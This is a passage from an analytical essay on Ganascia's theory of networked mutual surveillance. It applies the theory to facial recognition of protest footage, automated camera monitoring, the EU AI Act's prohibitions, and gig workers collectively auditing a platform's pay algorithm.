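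Ganascia was hopeful about the danger that Orwell described, but he worried about people who cheat the ranking. In the abstract, he names Google as a place where this happens, but he does not discuss what Google can learn about the people who search, or what it might gain by choosing the order of the results.

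## What does his analysis say about privacy and the governance of AI?

Ganascia's 2009 and 2010 texts concern cameras, data mining and the web. He discussed AI's role in surveillance later, in an interview during the Covid-19 pandemic and in a 2022 book. Applying the Catopticon to facial recognition or European AI law goes beyond what he wrote about it, so any conclusions are inferences from his work.

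Ganascia's two lists of ethical problems suggest that the protections people need depend on who uses AI to watch them. If AI strengthens a central watcher, people mainly need limits on what that watcher can see. They also need fair rankings and rules about anonymity if AI spreads through a society where people watch each other.

### Grid democracy

By 2015 Ganascia doubted that anyone could predict a society's politics from the shape of its network. The web connected everybody, yet populism was growing in Europe, and traditional Islamic parties had gained strength after the Arab Spring. This doubt also counts against his earlier argument, because the Catopticon describes little more than the shape of a network, meaning who can see whom and who can talk to whom.

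Ganascia compares how institutions work with how computer processors work. The assembly of an ancient Greek city resembles a single processor because it makes every decision in one place. A school system resembles several processors running the same instructions on different data, because many classes follow one curriculum. He thinks modern politics increasingly resembles grid computing, in which separate machines across the internet take on pieces of work when they are free. He calls this "grid democracy". Companies, charities and associations join in decisions as stakeholders, each with its own agenda, and increasingly replace elected representatives.

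Ganascia concludes that societies must redesign voting and public consultation, just as programmers have to rewrite their programs when they move to a parallel machine. He welcomes the decline of old hierarchies. But democracy is also losing many of its own institutions, and he fears that it may not survive without them.

His most hopeful example is Wikipedia, which claimed to have no hierarchy. Equality among its contributors worked, to the extent that it did, because some people had the job of protecting it. In 2012 Wikipedia had about 77,000 registered contributors and 700 administrators, so fewer than 1% had an administrator's powers to enforce the rules. It also had an arbitration committee, and companies that tried to improve the articles about themselves could lose the right to edit them.

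Things went less well in health care, where patients' associations won a place in negotiations with governments and drug companies, but then hired permanent staff and accepted money from industry. Many patients left and found one another online, while the associations kept their official seats. The French doctors who attacked the flu vaccination plan online similarly bypassed their profession's official bodies.

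Ganascia's answer is "epistemic responsibility", an idea he takes from the philosopher Judith Simon. He wants society to condemn spreading false knowledge on ethical grounds. But by his own account, the web had discredited the medical authorities even where they were right, so it is hard to see who could persuade the public that the dissenting doctors were wrong.

### Privacy in the pandemic

Ganascia had to apply his views to a real proposal in spring 2020, when he chaired the CNRS ethics committee and France was debating a phone app to warn people who had come close to someone with Covid-19. In the CNRS Le Journal interview *Des applis numériques pour lutter contre la pandémie*, he explained why satellite positioning worried people more than Bluetooth, the short-range radio link between phones. Satellite positioning records all of a person's movements, and it would also raise false alarms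 because it is accurate only to about ten metres. Bluetooth records only which phones came near each other, though he warned that it was not designed to measure distance.

Ganascia set conditions even for an app that used Bluetooth. Its use should be voluntary, and it should collect as little data as possible, give few people access to that data, and replace each name with an encrypted identifier.

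He was far more hostile to facial recognition, which China was using to check that contagious people stayed at home. He called it an extremely strong intrusion into private life, and expected a state that had paid for such a system to keep finding new uses for it. He also thought it impractical in France. The technique needed several pictures of each person, he said, and the state had only poor-quality identity photographs. Social networks had better ones, but the law did not let the state use them, and relying on them would have made the state dependent on those companies.

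The practical obstacle has largely gone, because current systems can search for a face from one clear photograph and the pictures are easy to get. Feldstein (2022), in *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, reports that US public agencies were using software from Clearview AI, which collected its pictures from social media. Ganascia's worry about reuse is more relevant today than this obstacle.

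He also asked who would hold the data. He trusted the French state more than private companies, because parliament can supervise the state, whereas large companies are rich and partly escape national law. He noted with approval that Inria and Fraunhofer, public research bodies in France and Germany, had designed the method behind the French app. Snowden's disclosures make his confidence in parliamentary supervision look somewhat generous. He was now asking who should run a central system of surveillance, a question that does not arise in the Catopticon because it has no central observer.

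### "Servitudes virtuelles"

Ganascia's 2022 book, whose title means "virtual servitudes", came out in paperback in June 2025. In it, he argues that AI techniques manipulate the flows of text, images and sound that influence people's lives, without their knowledge. Seuil's announcement quotes him comparing this deception to counterfeit money. The comparison fits his older work well, because if an audience brings power, fake reviews and purchased views are a way to forge that power.

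In the book, Ganascia also attacks the usual ethics of AI. According to Seuil's summary, he complains that committees mostly produce recommendations with no effect, and that some of these repeat outdated fears while avoiding obvious risks, such as extensive tracking and techniques for capturing the brain's desires. A review of the book, *Vivre parmi les machines intelligentes*, adds that he considers appeals to dignity or privacy often beside the point, while projects that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have openly described, and that could bypass individual choice, provoke no protest. The reviewer also quotes his warning that Europe must recover its nerve or see the idea of sovereignty disappear under pressure from web companies and authoritarian states such as China and Russia.

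Ganascia had chaired a national ethics committee until the year before, so he knew what such committees can and cannot do. His complaint about privacy is harder to accept. Extensive tracking is clearly a privacy problem, and his own conditions for the Covid app were mostly privacy rules. He may mean that a committee achieves little by praising privacy in general and should instead say who may collect which data. That would fit what he did in 2020.

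### Searching a bystander's video

Ganascia's favourite example is the onlooker who films police violence, but police can now search that footage. Waydell Carvalho made this point in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on 10 June 2026, in an article excerpted in Climateer Investing's *We Are Crowdsourcing the Panopticon* (2026). Carvalho accepts that such footage can contradict official accounts and create consequences for officials, but points out that the authorities also routinely feed it into their own databases.

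Suppose a woman films officers hitting a demonstrator and posts the video. The video also shows forty other people in the crowd. An investigator downloads it, and software picks out the frames in which a face is large and sharp enough to use. A neural network then converts each face into a list of several hundred numbers. It has been trained to produce similar lists only for pictures of the same person. The software compares each list with lists computed from photographs of named people and returns the closest matches in order. The investigator picks a likely match and looks for other evidence, such as the person's own posts. If the police keep the faces from the video, they can also compare future footage with them.

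The woman wanted to expose the officers, but she may have helped them identify the forty bystanders. The officers' faces are in the video too, and in principle anyone could search for them. But an ordinary citizen has no access to police photographs or identity records, and the software can't easily recognize an officer in a helmet.

The search can also identify the wrong person. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. Searching ten million photographs for a single face would then produce about 100 false matches, and if the person in the video isn't in the database, every match would be false.

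States were trying to do this before the software was good enough. During the Iranian protests of 2009, in which Neda Agha-Soltan died, a website linked to the Revolutionary Guards published photographs of protesters and asked the public to name them. Facial recognition makes the public's help less necessary. But not every such search is an abuse. Feldstein notes that American police relied heavily on social media and facial recognition to identify suspects in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Many of the attackers had filmed themselves, and plenty of people who dislike police surveillance were glad that the police searched for them.

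Carvalho's article also mentions that civil liberties groups have warned about adding facial recognition to consumer smart glasses. That would be closer to Ganascia's society, since anyone who bought a pair could identify strangers in the street. It would also make his problem of anonymity much more serious. A stalker could learn a woman's name by looking at her, and she would have no way of knowing.

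### When software does the watching

In the Catopticon, people can watch far more than they have time for, and guards have the same problem. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at more than 600 million. If one guard could follow ten screens, watching every camera would take 60 million guards at any moment, or 180 million in three daily shifts, which is nearly a quarter of China's workforce.

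Software can watch every camera and call a guard only when it detects something. To take invented rates, suppose each camera raises one false alarm a month and an officer can check 200 alarms a day. The cameras would then raise 20 million false alarms a day, which 100,000 officers could check. People would still have to check the alarms, but the state needs far fewer people for that than for watching the screens.

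France tried a limited version at the 2024 Paris Olympics. Sorbonne Université's *La vidéosurveillance algorithmique* describes the aim as adding image analysis to existing cameras so that operators could monitor more of them. The law that allowed the trial excluded facial recognition, which China has used in crowds for years. R Street Institute's *Forget the Singularity* gives the example of a man whom police found among 60,000 people at a pop concert in 2018.

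Schneier on Security expects that governments will go on to automate punishment. A system could recognize a face, look up the person's record and issue a fine at once, without anyone checking the alarm. It predicts that this would chill democracy and social progress, because people would avoid anything that a machine might penalize. This is a forecast, and people can at least appeal a mistaken fine. But automatic punishment would supply the control that Ganascia attributed, rather too quickly, to watching alone.

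Citizens can use AI to search videos too, and a volunteer today can get through more public footage than a newsroom could in 2009. But the volunteer can search only what people chose to publish, while a government has its own cameras, identity photographs and legal powers to demand records, and a large platform has a record of everything its users do there. This undercuts Ganascia's thesis that power goes to those who are seen, because an organization that can watch millions of people at once and act on what it finds gains a great advantage from watching.

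Bax (2025), in *Rise of the algopticon*, calls this arrangement the "algopticon". He takes the word from Rabih Jamil, who used it in 2020 for the way Uber's software monitors, ranks and disciplines its drivers, and extends it to a society in which algorithms monitor everyone. Software turns what people do into data, sorts people into categories, predicts what they will do next and acts on the prediction, for instance by changing a driver's ranking or refusing someone a loan. According to one report that Bax cites, Facebook's system was already making more than six million predictions a second in 2016.

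Bentham's prisoners never knew whether anyone was watching them. In the algopticon, inspection takes so few resources that somebody's software is probably monitoring people. Bax concludes that people can assume that a system records them, but are now uncertain how it has classified them and what it will do as a result.

Bax also discusses the "omnipticon", Serdar's 2023 term for a networked society in which everyone watches everyone. This is close to Ganascia's Catopticon, except that Serdar stresses the pressure to conform. Bax argues that the algopticon absorbs all such earlier models, preserving and transforming them as later stages of history do in Hegel's philosophy. This claim is so broad that loyalty cards, predictive policing and fitness trackers all count as evidence for it. Calling the system "decentralized" is also misleading, since Bax himself says that power is concentrated among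 those who control the algorithms. The sensors may be everywhere, but Uber's drivers, for example, all deal with a single company. Bax ends by calling for accountability, transparency and democratic oversight, the kind of general recommendation that Ganascia finds empty.

### What European law forbids

The European Union has gone beyond recommendations. Ho-Dac (2024) explains in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* that the EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and that organizations must comply in stages. The prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

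One prohibition covers AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security camera footage, which is essentially Clearview's method. The prohibition protects the forty people in the bystander's video from a company that copies every face it can find, but it doesn't stop police from comparing those faces with photographs they already hold lawfully.

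Another prohibition stops police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, except to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow such identification, and a court or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

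A search of yesterday's video isn't live, so this second prohibition doesn't apply to it. The Act classes such searches as high-risk and forbids police to use them in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime. Police generally need approval within 48 hours, but not for the first identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime. A demonstrator whom police suspect of throwing a bottle therefore has less protection from a search of a stranger's video than from a live camera.

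Even these weaker rules may be delayed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but left both prohibitions in place. The European Parliament completed its first reading of the amending package in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements* (2026).

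Most of these rules address surveillance from above. They limit what the police and companies can see, though the Act exempts systems used only for national security, which leaves out much of what Snowden exposed. The Act covers little of the watching that happens among equals. Someone who uses smart glasses for purely personal reasons has no duties under it as a user of AI, although the company that sells the glasses may have some, and data protection law may apply. The closest law to what Ganascia wanted for rankings is the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires online platforms to explain the main criteria they use to recommend content.

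### Workers who watch the platform

Gig workers, who take separate jobs through an app, have found a way to watch from below without a camera. In 2020 Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, stopped paying its shoppers $5 plus 7.5% of each order. It switched to an unpublished formula based on the effort its software estimated for each job. Shoppers could see only their own pay, so none of them could tell whether a bad week was due to bad luck or the new formula.

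Willy Solis, a shopper in Texas, began collecting pay records from colleagues. Dan Calacci, a researcher at MIT, then built a tool that let shoppers send in screenshots of their pay by text message. It read the figures and compared what each person had earned with what the old formula would have paid. More than 200 shoppers contributed, and about 40% of them were earning less.

The app had isolated the shoppers from one another, much as Bentham's walls isolated prisoners, and they overcame this by comparing notes. The 40% may not hold for all of Shipt's workforce, because the shoppers were volunteers and people who suspected a pay cut had more reason to join. The shoppers could show how the formula had affected their pay, but they couldn't see the formula or make Shipt change it.

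The EU's directive on platform work partly fixes this. It requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and to explain important decisions, such as suspending an account. Workers also gain the right to have a human review those decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.
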